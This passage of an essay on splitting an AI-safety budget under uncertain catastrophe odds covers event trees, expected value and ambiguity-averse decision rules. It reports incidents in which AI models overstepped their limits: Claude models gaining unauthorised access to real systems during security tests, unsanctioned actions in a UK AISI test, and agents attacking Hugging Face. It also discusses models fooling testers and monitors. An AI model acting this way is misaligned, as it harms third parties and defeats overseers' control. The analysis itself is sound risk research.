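| Monitoring and human action fail to stop it | 10% |

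Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.1%. With the tree, people who disagree about the total can find out which step they disagree about, and some steps are easier to study than the whole. For instance, a laboratory can deliberately give a model a dangerous aim and see how often its testers find it.

Errors in the four probabilities multiply. If all four are too low by a factor of two, the true total is 1.6%, and if all are too high by the same factor, it is about 0.006%. Nuclear engineers can narrow such errors with records of how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have few comparable records. The steps also depend on one another. A model that can fool its testers can probably also fool the people monitoring it, so the last probability might be 50% instead of 10%, which would raise the total to 0.5%. The tree also leaves out any pathway that nobody thought to include.

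Companies already reason in a similar way, mostly in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a chain of claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely in the company's models and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. A reader who takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and an 80% chance that the safeguards work would multiply 1% by the 20% chance of failure and get 0.2%. Another reader might take them to mean 5% and 60%, multiply 5% by 40%, and get 2%, which is ten times as high. Neither estimate includes the probability that a misaligned model would attempt something catastrophic.

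### What precursors add

A *precursor* is an event that goes part of the way along the tree and then stops. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

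The search for these cases shows how hard it is to turn precursors into a rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed internet access, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

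None of these fractions is the rate in ordinary use. The models were working on hacking tasks with their usual cyber safeguards off, and many of the 481 million transcripts probably gave them no opportunity to do anything similar. Even an exact rate for such incidents would cover only the early part of the tree. To estimate *p*, an analyst would also need the fraction of incidents that become catastrophes, and none of the handful observed so far has become one.

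Precursor incidents can still change the estimate. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to annual chances of 1% and 0.01%, which average 0.505%. Four years without a catastrophe lower the average only to 0.495%. If the analyst thinks the observed precursors are three times as likely under the higher figure, the average rises to 0.75%. The precursors therefore change the estimate much more than the four years do, but the factor of three is a judgement. Someone who thought such incidents about equally likely under either figure would use a factor near one and hardly change the estimate.

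Some evidence suggests that they are not limited to one company. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed patterns across the industry and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Painter is president of METR, which evaluates AI models independently.

METR's researchers also examined how well a company can judge the remaining steps. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment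 training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

An estimate that is low because models are limited may not stay low for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written in November with much more access to company data, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. An analyst using the event tree should therefore revisit the steps that depend on capability whenever a much stronger model appears, even without new incidents.

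### Scenarios priced by underwriters

Event trees and expert surveys start from dangers that somebody has already named. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main limitation of current work on catastrophic AI risk. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Data on past losses cover only the first group. An event nobody has imagined gets no probability estimate, which has the same effect in a calculation as a probability of zero.

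In the proposed remedy, one team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes, including their possible causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. Decision-makers combine the results and the process starts again, so that over time more events move from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other.

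The calculation at the end is simple. In the running example, a single catastrophe with *p* = 0.1% and *L* = $1 trillion has an expected loss of $1,000 million a year. Underwriters might replace it with three scenarios:

| Scenario | Annual probability | Loss | Expected loss ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1 in 200 | $50 billion | 250 |
| Middle | 1 in 2,000 | $1 trillion | 500 |
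| Larger | 1 in 20,000 | $5 trillion | 250 |

The total is the same, but each row is now based on a scenario that other people can criticise. Adding a fourth scenario would raise the total unless the underwriters lowered another figure, so a team could raise the estimate by writing more scenarios without learning anything new. Carpenter and colleagues think the process can also restrain pessimism, because writing a scenario out in detail can show that it is implausible. But the detail could also increase pessimism, because people often find a vivid, specific story easier to believe even though each added detail makes it less probable.

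*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) urges the American government to require insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical scenarios involving the most severe AI risks, as it already does for terrorist attacks. One terrorism exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. But insurers in that exercise only had to estimate what the attack would cost, not how likely it was. The precedent is therefore better evidence that underwriters could help to estimate the loss from an AI catastrophe (*L*) than that they could estimate its probability (*p*).

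### The range for the running example

From here on, the running example assumes that *p* lies between 0.01% and 1% a year, with a best estimate of 0.1%. The *best estimate* is the single value an analyst would give if made to choose one. These three numbers are assumptions and do not come from any study.

The published forecasts from the institute's experts and AI models fall inside the range, although they were for something much worse than a $1 trillion loss and did not consider misalignment alone. The Delphi figures for misalignment are above the range, but would fall inside it if a $1 trillion loss is about a tenth as likely as a $100 billion one. Some serious views fall outside the range. Irving's 50% is above it whether spread over ten years or fifty, and the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 is below it, at less than 0.002% a year, though their figure is for an existential catastrophe. An organisation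 that finds either view credible should use a wider range.

The best estimate, 0.1%, is ten times the bottom of the range (0.01%) and a tenth of the top (1%). An analyst who gives the two ends equal weight will get their ordinary average, 0.505%, which is about five times the best estimate.

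## Dividing the budget by expected value

The most widely used rule for comparing the two kinds of loss is to choose the plan with the lowest expected loss. For a budget, this means moving money to the use where the next dollar prevents more expected loss. At the best split, the last dollar spent on each use prevents the same expected loss.

The running example gives these savings per dollar when *p*, the annual chance of catastrophe, is 0.1%:

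| Spending on each use | Operational work | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Next $40 million | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Next $40 million | $1.50 | $1.25 |

Moving $40 million from operational to alignment work turns Plan A into Plan B. Each dollar moved gives up $1.50 and gains $2.00. Each further dollar moved, towards Plan C, would give up $3.00 and gain $1.25, so the decision-maker should stop at Plan B. The two returns never become exactly equal because they fall in steps here.

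A common alternative is to spend in proportion to the size of each risk. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises this. With expected losses of $400 million from operational failures and $1,000 million from catastrophe, the proportional rule would put about $29 million into operational work and $71 million into alignment. The expected loss would then be about $1,157 million, $37 million more than under Plan B. The rule goes wrong because it doesn't account for what the money achieves, so the split would be the same even if alignment work had no effect.

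Falling returns also limit how much is worth spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI a result that Gordon and Loeb proved for information security in 2002. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. If *p* is 0.01%, the expected loss from catastrophe is $100 million a year. If alignment work behaves like security spending, no more than $37 million of it is worthwhile, and Plans B and C both exceed that amount.

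### Break-even probabilities

The *break-even probability* is the probability of catastrophe at which two plans have the same expected loss. For Plans A and B:

160 + 0.98*pL* = 220 + 0.90*pL*

so 0.08*pL* = 60 and *pL* = $750 million. With *L*, the cost of a catastrophe, at $1 trillion, *p* is 0.075%. For Plans B and C, 0.05*pL* = 120, which gives *pL* = $2,400 million and *p* = 0.24%. Plan A is therefore best below 0.075%, Plan B from there to 0.24%, and Plan C above that. The best estimate, 0.1%, selects Plan B.

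A decision-maker who uses break-evens only needs to know whether *p* is above or below each of two numbers, but the example's assumed range of 0.01% to 1% includes both.

The break-evens also depend on the other figures. Both double, to 0.15% and 0.48%, if operational losses are $800 million instead of $400 million, or if alignment work is half as effective as in the table. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, they fall to a tenth of their original values.

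### Averaging estimates that disagree

Suppose three experts put *p* at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and the decision-maker finds them equally credible. Expected loss is linear in *p*, so averaging the three expected losses gives the same result as calculating the expected loss from the average probability. That average is 0.37%, at which the decision-maker would choose Plan C.

| *p* | Plan A ($ million) | Plan B ($ million) | Plan C ($ million) |
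|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | **258** | 310 | 425 |
| 0.1% | 1,140 | **1,120** | 1,190 |
| 1% | 9,960 | 9,220 | **8,840** |
| Average | 3,786 | 3,550 | **3,485** |

The average favors Plan C, although two of the three experts would reject it, because the highest estimate of 1% accounts for 90% of the average. Changing the lowest estimate from 0.01% to zero hardly moves the average, but halving the highest to 0.5% lowers the average to 0.2%, which favors Plan B. If the two lower estimates share the remaining weight equally, giving the 1% estimate about 20% of the weight is enough to favor Plan C.

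This is what the rule should do if the experts are equally credible. Compared with Plan B, Plan C loses $115 million if the lowest estimate is right and $70 million if the middle one is, but it saves $380 million if the highest is right. Using the median estimate, 0.1%, would select Plan B, but it would ignore how much is at stake if the highest estimate is correct. The decision-maker should check the highest estimate most carefully, because one overconfident expert could determine the whole budget.

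### The case for the rule

Part of the case for this approach is mathematical. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions for consistent choice and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and chose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how good or bad the decision-maker considers an outcome. One condition is that people can rank any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two plans should depend only on the circumstances in which their results differ. If a particular fault would do the same harm under Plans A and B, that harm shouldn't affect the choice between them.

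The calculations above add up dollars, which treats a $1 trillion loss as exactly a thousand times as bad as a $1 billion loss. Savage's theorem doesn't justify this, because it concerns utility, and a decision-maker may reasonably consider the larger loss more than a thousand times as bad. The theorem also doesn't determine which probability to use, so a person who puts *p* at 50% and a person who puts it at one in a billion can both satisfy all its conditions.

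The rule also keeps separate decisions consistent. Suppose a funder has two offices, each with $100 million and each facing a separate version of the choice in the running example. One acts as if *p* were 0.05% and chooses Plan A, while the other acts as if it were 0.3% and chooses Plan C. Together they leave $500 million of operational losses and cut the two catastrophe risks by 2% and 15%. If both had chosen Plan B, they would have left $440 million of operational losses and cut each risk by 10%. As long as the two risks are equally large, choosing Plan B in both offices leaves smaller operational losses and cuts the combined catastrophe risk by more, whatever the true value of *p*.

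Insurers and product teams have good reason to use expected value, because their gains and losses average out over many decisions. That reason is weak for catastrophic risks, since nobody faces enough trillion-dollar catastrophes for the losses to average out.

Defenders of the rule also point out that a laboratory that refuses to name a probability still relies on one. If it chooses Plan A and accepts the table's other figures, it is acting as if *p* were below 0.075%. But a laboratory could accept a *p* of 0.1% and still choose Plan A because it expects less from the research. At that probability, Plan B beats Plan A only if the extra $40 million removes at least another 6% of the catastrophe risk, and the table assumes 8%.

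### Applying the rule to total spending

Economists have used expected value to ask how much society should spend on AI safety and who should pay for it. Their models show which assumptions matter most, but don't cover the split between operational and alignment work.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with Covid-19, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

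American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this is roughly 5% of GDP a year, without accounting for how well the spending works.

In Jones's model, people give up a share of their income each year for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction. Without any spending the risk is 1%, close to what *p* = 0.1% a year implies over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs, and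 spending nothing was best in 33%. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these runs.

The result depends heavily on how well the spending works and how large the risk is. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best level of spending falls to 7.2%. If spending is five times less effective than Jones first assumes, or the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level is zero.

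The 15.8% is also hard to reconcile with a life worth $10 million. Jones bases the value of life in the model on annual consumption of $56,000 per person, and spending 15.8% of that for ten years comes to about $88,000. This reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000. Jones's opening calculation spreads the benefit over the years of spending, but the model appears to compare the whole benefit with one year's cost. If all ten years of spending are counted, the first dollar prevents only about 42 cents of expected loss, and the best amount to spend under Jones's main assumptions is zero. The first dollar would pay for itself only if spending a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the removable risk, instead of the half that the model assumes. Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP in most scenarios therefore requires safety work to be more effective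 than in the model.

Safety work could well be that effective. Under Jones's main assumptions, $400 billion would reduce the risk to Americans by only about 0.005 percentage points. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending the same sum on nuclear war, pandemics and AI would cut the probability of a global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, about five-ninths of the world's population, so the risk to Americans would fall by at least 0.055 points, about eleven times Jones's figure. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, discounted by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost. However, the 0.1 points is their judgement, and at most $10 billion of the spending is for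 AI.

Both calculations are useful only if a misaligned AI would cause harm. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines how a laboratory divides its computing power rather than its money. The laboratory initially devotes 50% to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Over 18 months, its models advance from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. A regulator wants to minimise the chance that humans lose control, but limits how much service customers may lose and how long any advance may be delayed.

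Gan compares the possible sources of extra safety computing at the margin, much as the running example compares dollars. In the main case, if customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees when it ends, taking a little more from customers removes 0.084 units of risk per unit of service lost. Taking it from capability research removes 0.062, so customers are the better source. If customers can use none of the freed power, capability research is better, at 0.111. It is also better if it starts with more than about 64% of the computing power. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests slowing capability research.

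In the main case, the best schedule that takes computing power only from customers devotes more than a third of computing power to safety at first, then returns to 5% by the halfway point of the models' advance. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance without extra safety work is lower.

Gan's figures are conditional on a scenario and are not offered as forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same group judged that a stricter safety regime would lower the chance to 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and set the effectiveness of safety research to match the group's judgement. In both cases the schedule roughly halves the accumulated risk, so the final probability depends mainly on the starting one. The model measures lost service with an index instead of dollars, so a laboratory can't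 use it to compare safety research with fixing operational faults.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a loss is large enough, its expected value can be enormous even when its probability is tiny. In Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to bring back a vast reward. However little the man believes this, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

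Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria or on research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value however small that chance is. Philosophers use *fanaticism* to mean the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

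The same thing can happen in the running example. Its $1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to only 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. The deaths of all 330 million Americans would come to $3,300 trillion, and Plan C would then be best whenever *p* exceeded about 1 in 1.4 million a year. If the decision-maker also counts trillions of people who might live in the future, almost any probability makes Plan C best, and operational failures no longer affect the choice.

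Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Beckstead and Thomas show that, whatever theory we use, we must accept a gamble like the final ticket, refuse some trade in which a tiny extra risk buys an arbitrarily larger gain, or deny that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X must be better than Z.

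A decision-maker could cap how bad any outcome can count as being, but would then have to refuse some of those trades. They could also ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result would depend on how they divide up time. A 0.01% annual chance is about 1 in 3.7 million per day and about 1% per century. Kokotajlo (2018) adds in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that views that rule out mainstream work on the long-term future also tend to rule out wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that if a formal theory produces absurd results when values are huge, people can set it aside for those cases without being irrational.

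The objection is much weaker if experts' estimates are not tiny and the calculation leaves out future generations. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and an average of 16.2%, that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley warn that answers to a similar earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. But even the much lower best estimate in the running example is far higher than the mugger's odds. At *p* = 0.1%, moving from Plan A to Plan B has a 1 in 12,500 chance each year of preventing a catastrophe. An American's annual chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,000, and governments spend heavily to reduce it.

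Leaving out future generations also puts a ceiling on the loss. Shulman and Thornley recommend this for government policy because counting future lives would justify extreme sacrifices today, which voters would reject. A related problem remains if analysts set no ceiling, as in the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about climate change.

### Noisy estimates of effectiveness

A higher probability of catastrophe doesn't make estimates of what alignment work achieves more accurate. These estimates are noisy, and choosing the programme with the highest one adds an upward bias, because that estimate is often too high by chance. If ten programmes are equally good and each estimate of how much they reduce *p* has a standard error of 6 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 9 points too high on average.

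The usual remedy is to *shrink* each estimate towards a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before seeing it:

adjusted estimate = prior average + *w* × (estimate − prior average)

Here *w* is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the variance of the estimate's error, so a noisier estimate has a smaller *w*. The formula assumes that the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

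In the running example, the extra $40 million for alignment in Plan B cuts *p* by another 8%. Suppose the 8% estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points, and that before seeing it the analyst expected such programmes to cut *p* by 2% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then *w* = 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 2 + 0.2 × (8 − 2) = 3.2%. At *p* = 0.1%, this cut is worth $32 million, less than the $60 million that the same money saves in operational work, so Plan A becomes the best choice.

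With a standard error of only 2 points, *w* is 0.69 and the adjusted estimate is about 6.2%, worth about $62 million. That is just enough to keep Plan B ahead. A modest study that made the estimate more precise could change the decision, which is one reason to value information as well as direct risk reduction.

Shrinkage is no reason to abandon the expected-value rule, because it only corrects one of the rule's inputs. It also helps with the mugger, since an extraordinary promise backed by almost no evidence should shrink to nearly nothing. But the result depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who expected such programmes to achieve 8% would leave the estimate unchanged, and one who expected 12% would raise it. A charity can draw its prior from hundreds of past health programmes, while nobody has a record of how much past alignment programmes reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The analyst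 should shrink operational estimates too, but much less, because incident counts make them more precise.

### A single number for an unknown probability

The remaining objection is that a precise *p* hides how little anyone knows. Two laboratory directors who both estimate *p* at 0.1% will choose the same plan under this rule, even if one trusts the figure much more than the other. Some people would prefer to act more cautiously when they don't know the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, but the rule doesn't account for this preference.

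Choosing a single number for an unknown probability also involves arbitrary choices. Suppose an analyst knows only that *p* lies between 0.01% and 1%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 0.505%, which selects Plan C. If equal proportional steps are equally likely, so that *p* is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, the average is about 0.215%, which selects Plan B. Both assumptions are reasonable when the analyst knows only the range.

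Defenders reply that a stated probability at least lets other people see and challenge the reasoning. They can add that a small error in *p* near a break-even point adds little to the expected loss. At 0.215%, for example, Plan B is only about $12 million better than Plan C. But larger errors add much more. If *p* is really 1%, choosing Plan B instead of Plan C adds $380 million to the expected loss, and if it is really 0.01%, choosing Plan C instead of Plan A adds $167 million.

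## Dividing the budget with a range of probabilities

A decision-maker who finds any single value of *p* arbitrary can use the whole range, which in the running example is 0.01% to 1% a year. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing with a range. For the $100 million, some of these rules select a single plan, and others allow any of the three.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for keeping a range comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In one version, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

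| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| 2 | Blue | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $67 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 to $100 |
| 4 | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Many people prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2, and Bet 4 to Bet 3. No single probability for blue can explain both preferences. Choosing Bet 1 over Bet 2 implies believing that red is more likely than blue, but choosing Bet 4 over Bet 3 implies believing the opposite, since yellow wins in both Bet 3 and Bet 4. The pair of choices also violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because Bets 3 and 4 are Bets 1 and 2 with an extra $100 if the ball is yellow.

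A range of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected payment will prefer Bet 1 ($33 against $0) and Bet 4 ($67 against $33). Ellsberg thought that such people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without expecting it to happen. Savage himself made the same choices when Ellsberg tested him.

Whether the choices are reasonable is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume. It also describes a simpler explanation, that people suspect anyone offering a bet with unknown odds knows something they don't. Someone with this suspicion could still have a single probability for everything. A regulator might have a similar reason to distrust a laboratory's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe,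 even though nobody is offering a bet on one.

### Credal sets

A *credal set* is the set of all probability assignments the evidence leaves open. For the urn, it contains every assignment that gives red a probability of 1/3, blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. In the running example, each member gives *p* a single value, and together the members cover every value from 0.01% to 1%.

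People may want a credal set for two reasons. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) contrasts strict Bayesians, who think a rational person always has a definite probability but may be able to state it only roughly, with others who think the judgement itself can be indefinite. A laboratory director who would settle on 0.2% after a week's thought has the first kind of range and can narrow it by thinking more. If the evidence doesn't support any particular number, the range will remain however long the director thinks.

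A plan's *lower expected loss* is its smallest expected loss across the probabilities in the credal set, and its *upper expected loss* is the largest. In the running example, these are the losses at *p* = 0.01% and *p* = 1%. The expected loss therefore ranges from $258 million to $9,960 million for Plan A, $310 million to $9,220 million for Plan B, and $425 million to $8,840 million for Plan C.

The ranges overlap almost completely, but comparing them ignores that *p* is the same whichever plan the decision-maker chooses. A copy of Plan B that wasted $1 million would have nearly the same range as the original, yet it would be worse at every value of *p*. It is therefore better to compare plans in pairs at each value of *p*. For example, Plan B costs $52 million more than Plan A at the lowest value of *p* and $740 million less at the highest.

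### Rules that leave several plans open

Levi's rule is to consider only *E-admissible* plans, meaning those with the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the credal set. The range includes both break-even probabilities, 0.075% and 0.24%, so each of the three plans is best at some probability in it and is therefore E-admissible.

The statistician Peter Walley used a weaker test, *maximality*, which rejects a plan only if a single rival has a lower expected loss at every probability in the set. All three plans pass this test too, because each has the lowest expected loss at some probability in the set.

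The tests can differ when there are more options. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Four of the available bets are:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| On heads | 4 | 0 |
| On tails | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 |
| Safe | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The safe bet is never the best, because at every possible chance of heads one of the others has an expected payment of at least 2.4. But no single bet beats it across the whole range. The mixed bet, for instance, does worse when the chance of heads is below 35%. The safe bet is therefore maximal but not E-admissible. Troffaes points out that a person could do better than the safe bet by choosing at random, with a 20% chance of taking the bet on tails and an 80% chance of taking the mixed bet. This has an expected payment of 2.4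 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is a good reason to prefer Levi's test.

Neither test helps to divide the safety budget, and considering only the three plans understates the problem. At *p* = 0.075%, every split between Plan A and Plan B has the same expected loss, and no other split does better. The same is true of every split between Plan B and Plan C at *p* = 0.24%. An organisation could therefore spend anything from $10 million to $90 million on alignment and defend the choice as E-admissible. A company under commercial pressure would probably pick the value of *p* that justified what it already wanted to do.

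Heal and Millner (2015) make a similar complaint in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* that a rule requiring every probability assignment to agree does not rank one policy above its rival even if 999 out of 1,000 plausible assignments favour it. The economist Truman Bewley added an assumption of inertia, so that people keep their current plan unless another is better under every assignment. In the running example, a laboratory already following Plan A and a funder already following Plan C would each keep their plan, even if both had the same evidence.

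Defenders reply that a rule shouldn't settle a question that the evidence leaves open. The rules also become more useful as the range of probabilities narrows. If research narrowed it to between 0.05% and 0.2%, Plan C would no longer be E-admissible. Levi also allowed a further test for choosing among the remaining plans, such as comparing how bad their worst results could be, but much of the disagreement is over which test to use.

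### Judging plans by their worst case

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) requires, as Savage does, that a person can rank any two options. It weakens the condition that corresponds to the sure-thing principle and adds a taste for hedging, so a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's urn shows why hedging might appeal. A $100 bet on blue could have an expected payment of zero, and so could a $100 bet on yellow. Someone who puts half the stake on each color will win $50 two times in three, so the expected payment is about $33 however many of the balls are blue.

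Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets their conditions acts as if they had a set of probabilities, found each option's lowest expected utility across that set, and chose the option for which it was highest. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. For losses, it means choosing the plan whose highest expected loss is smallest, which is Plan C at $8,840 million.

All three plans have their highest expected loss at *p* = 1%, so in this example the rule gives the same answer as assuming *p* is exactly 1%, and the best estimate and the bottom of the range don't affect the choice. However, the theorem doesn't require using the whole range the evidence allows, because its set of probabilities comes from a person's preferences. A mildly cautious director who acted as if *p* could be no higher than 0.2% would also meet the theorem's conditions, and would choose Plan B.

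### Giving the worst case only part of the weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in the early 1950s. The decision-maker gives a weight α to a plan's worst result and the remaining weight to its best:

score = α × upper expected loss + (1 − α) × lower expected loss

The rule selects the plan with the lowest score. That is Plan A if α is below 0.066, Plan B if α is between 0.066 and 0.232, and Plan C if α is above 0.232. Someone exactly halfway between optimism and pessimism has an α of 0.5, well above the threshold for Plan C, and would therefore choose it.

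Ellsberg proposed a rule that uses the best estimate as well, with a weight β for how much the decision-maker trusts it:

score = β × expected loss at the best estimate + (1 − β) × upper expected loss

Plan B ranks first only if β exceeds 0.844, and otherwise Plan C does. Plan A can't rank first because it isn't the best plan at either 0.1% or 1%. A decision-maker who trusts the best estimate fairly well, with β at 0.8, would still choose Plan C.

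In this example, both rules are equivalent to using expected value with a single value of *p*. Setting α at 0.15 gives the same ranking as setting *p* at about 0.16%. Choosing α is at least more transparent, because it separates what the decision-maker believes about the range from how cautious they want to be. But nobody can measure the right α any better than they can measure *p*.

### Smooth ambiguity

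The rules so far use only one or two points in the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all of it. The decision-maker gives each possible probability a weight μ for how plausible it is, calculates each plan's expected loss under it, and puts that loss through a curve φ before averaging:

score = sum of μ × φ(expected loss)

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected value. If φ gets steeper as losses grow, high expected losses receive more than proportional weight. As this steepening becomes extreme, the rule approaches maxmin. Klibanoff and colleagues emphasise that the model separates ambiguity from people's attitude to it. Two directors can agree on every μ and still choose different plans because one director's φ steepens more sharply.

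Suppose the decision-maker puts 45% weight on *p* = 0.01%, 45% on *p* = 0.1% and 10% on *p* = 1%. The average probability is about 0.15%, so Plan B does better on expected value. Let φ square each expected loss. The table gives the square root of the resulting score, to convert it back into millions of dollars.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,625 | **1,566** | 1,611 |
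| Smooth ambiguity, squared losses | 3,246 | 3,018 | **2,921** |

Plan C now ranks first. Heal and Millner explain this kind of change with adjusted weights, which multiply each μ by the slope of φ at that point. Under Plan B, the weight on *p* = 1% rises from 10% to about 59%. The decision-maker still believes 1% is unlikely to be right, but gives it most of the weight in deciding where to spend the next dollar.

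The model requires more judgement than a simple range does, because someone has to choose both the weights and the curve. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) later showed that the model follows from a new set of conditions on people's choices. They also studied a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. A company could believe that about the harms in its incident log, but hardly about a catastrophe that may happen once or never.

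### Requiring more confidence when more is at stake

The philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley have developed rules that use several nested ranges. The decision-maker is more confident that *p* lies in a wide range than in a narrow one, and chooses how much confidence to require based on what is at stake. The ranges below are again invented.

| Confidence required | Range for *p* | Plan with the smallest upper expected loss |
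|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% only | Plan B |
| Medium | 0.05% to 0.2% | Plan B |
| High | 0.01% to 1% | Plan C |

Under this approach, the two laboratory directors who both estimate *p* at 0.1% would choose different plans because one reached that figure more carefully. The careful director might be highly confident that *p* lies between 0.05% and 0.2%, and would choose Plan B even when the stakes are high. The hasty director would need the wider range to be equally confident, and would choose Plan C.

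It is hard to decide how much confidence a given stake requires. If the stakes are the size of the possible catastrophe, every decision about alignment work is high-stakes and the narrower ranges are never used. If the stakes are only the amount of money that could move between budgets, making a small grant might require little confidence and allocating the whole $100 million much more.

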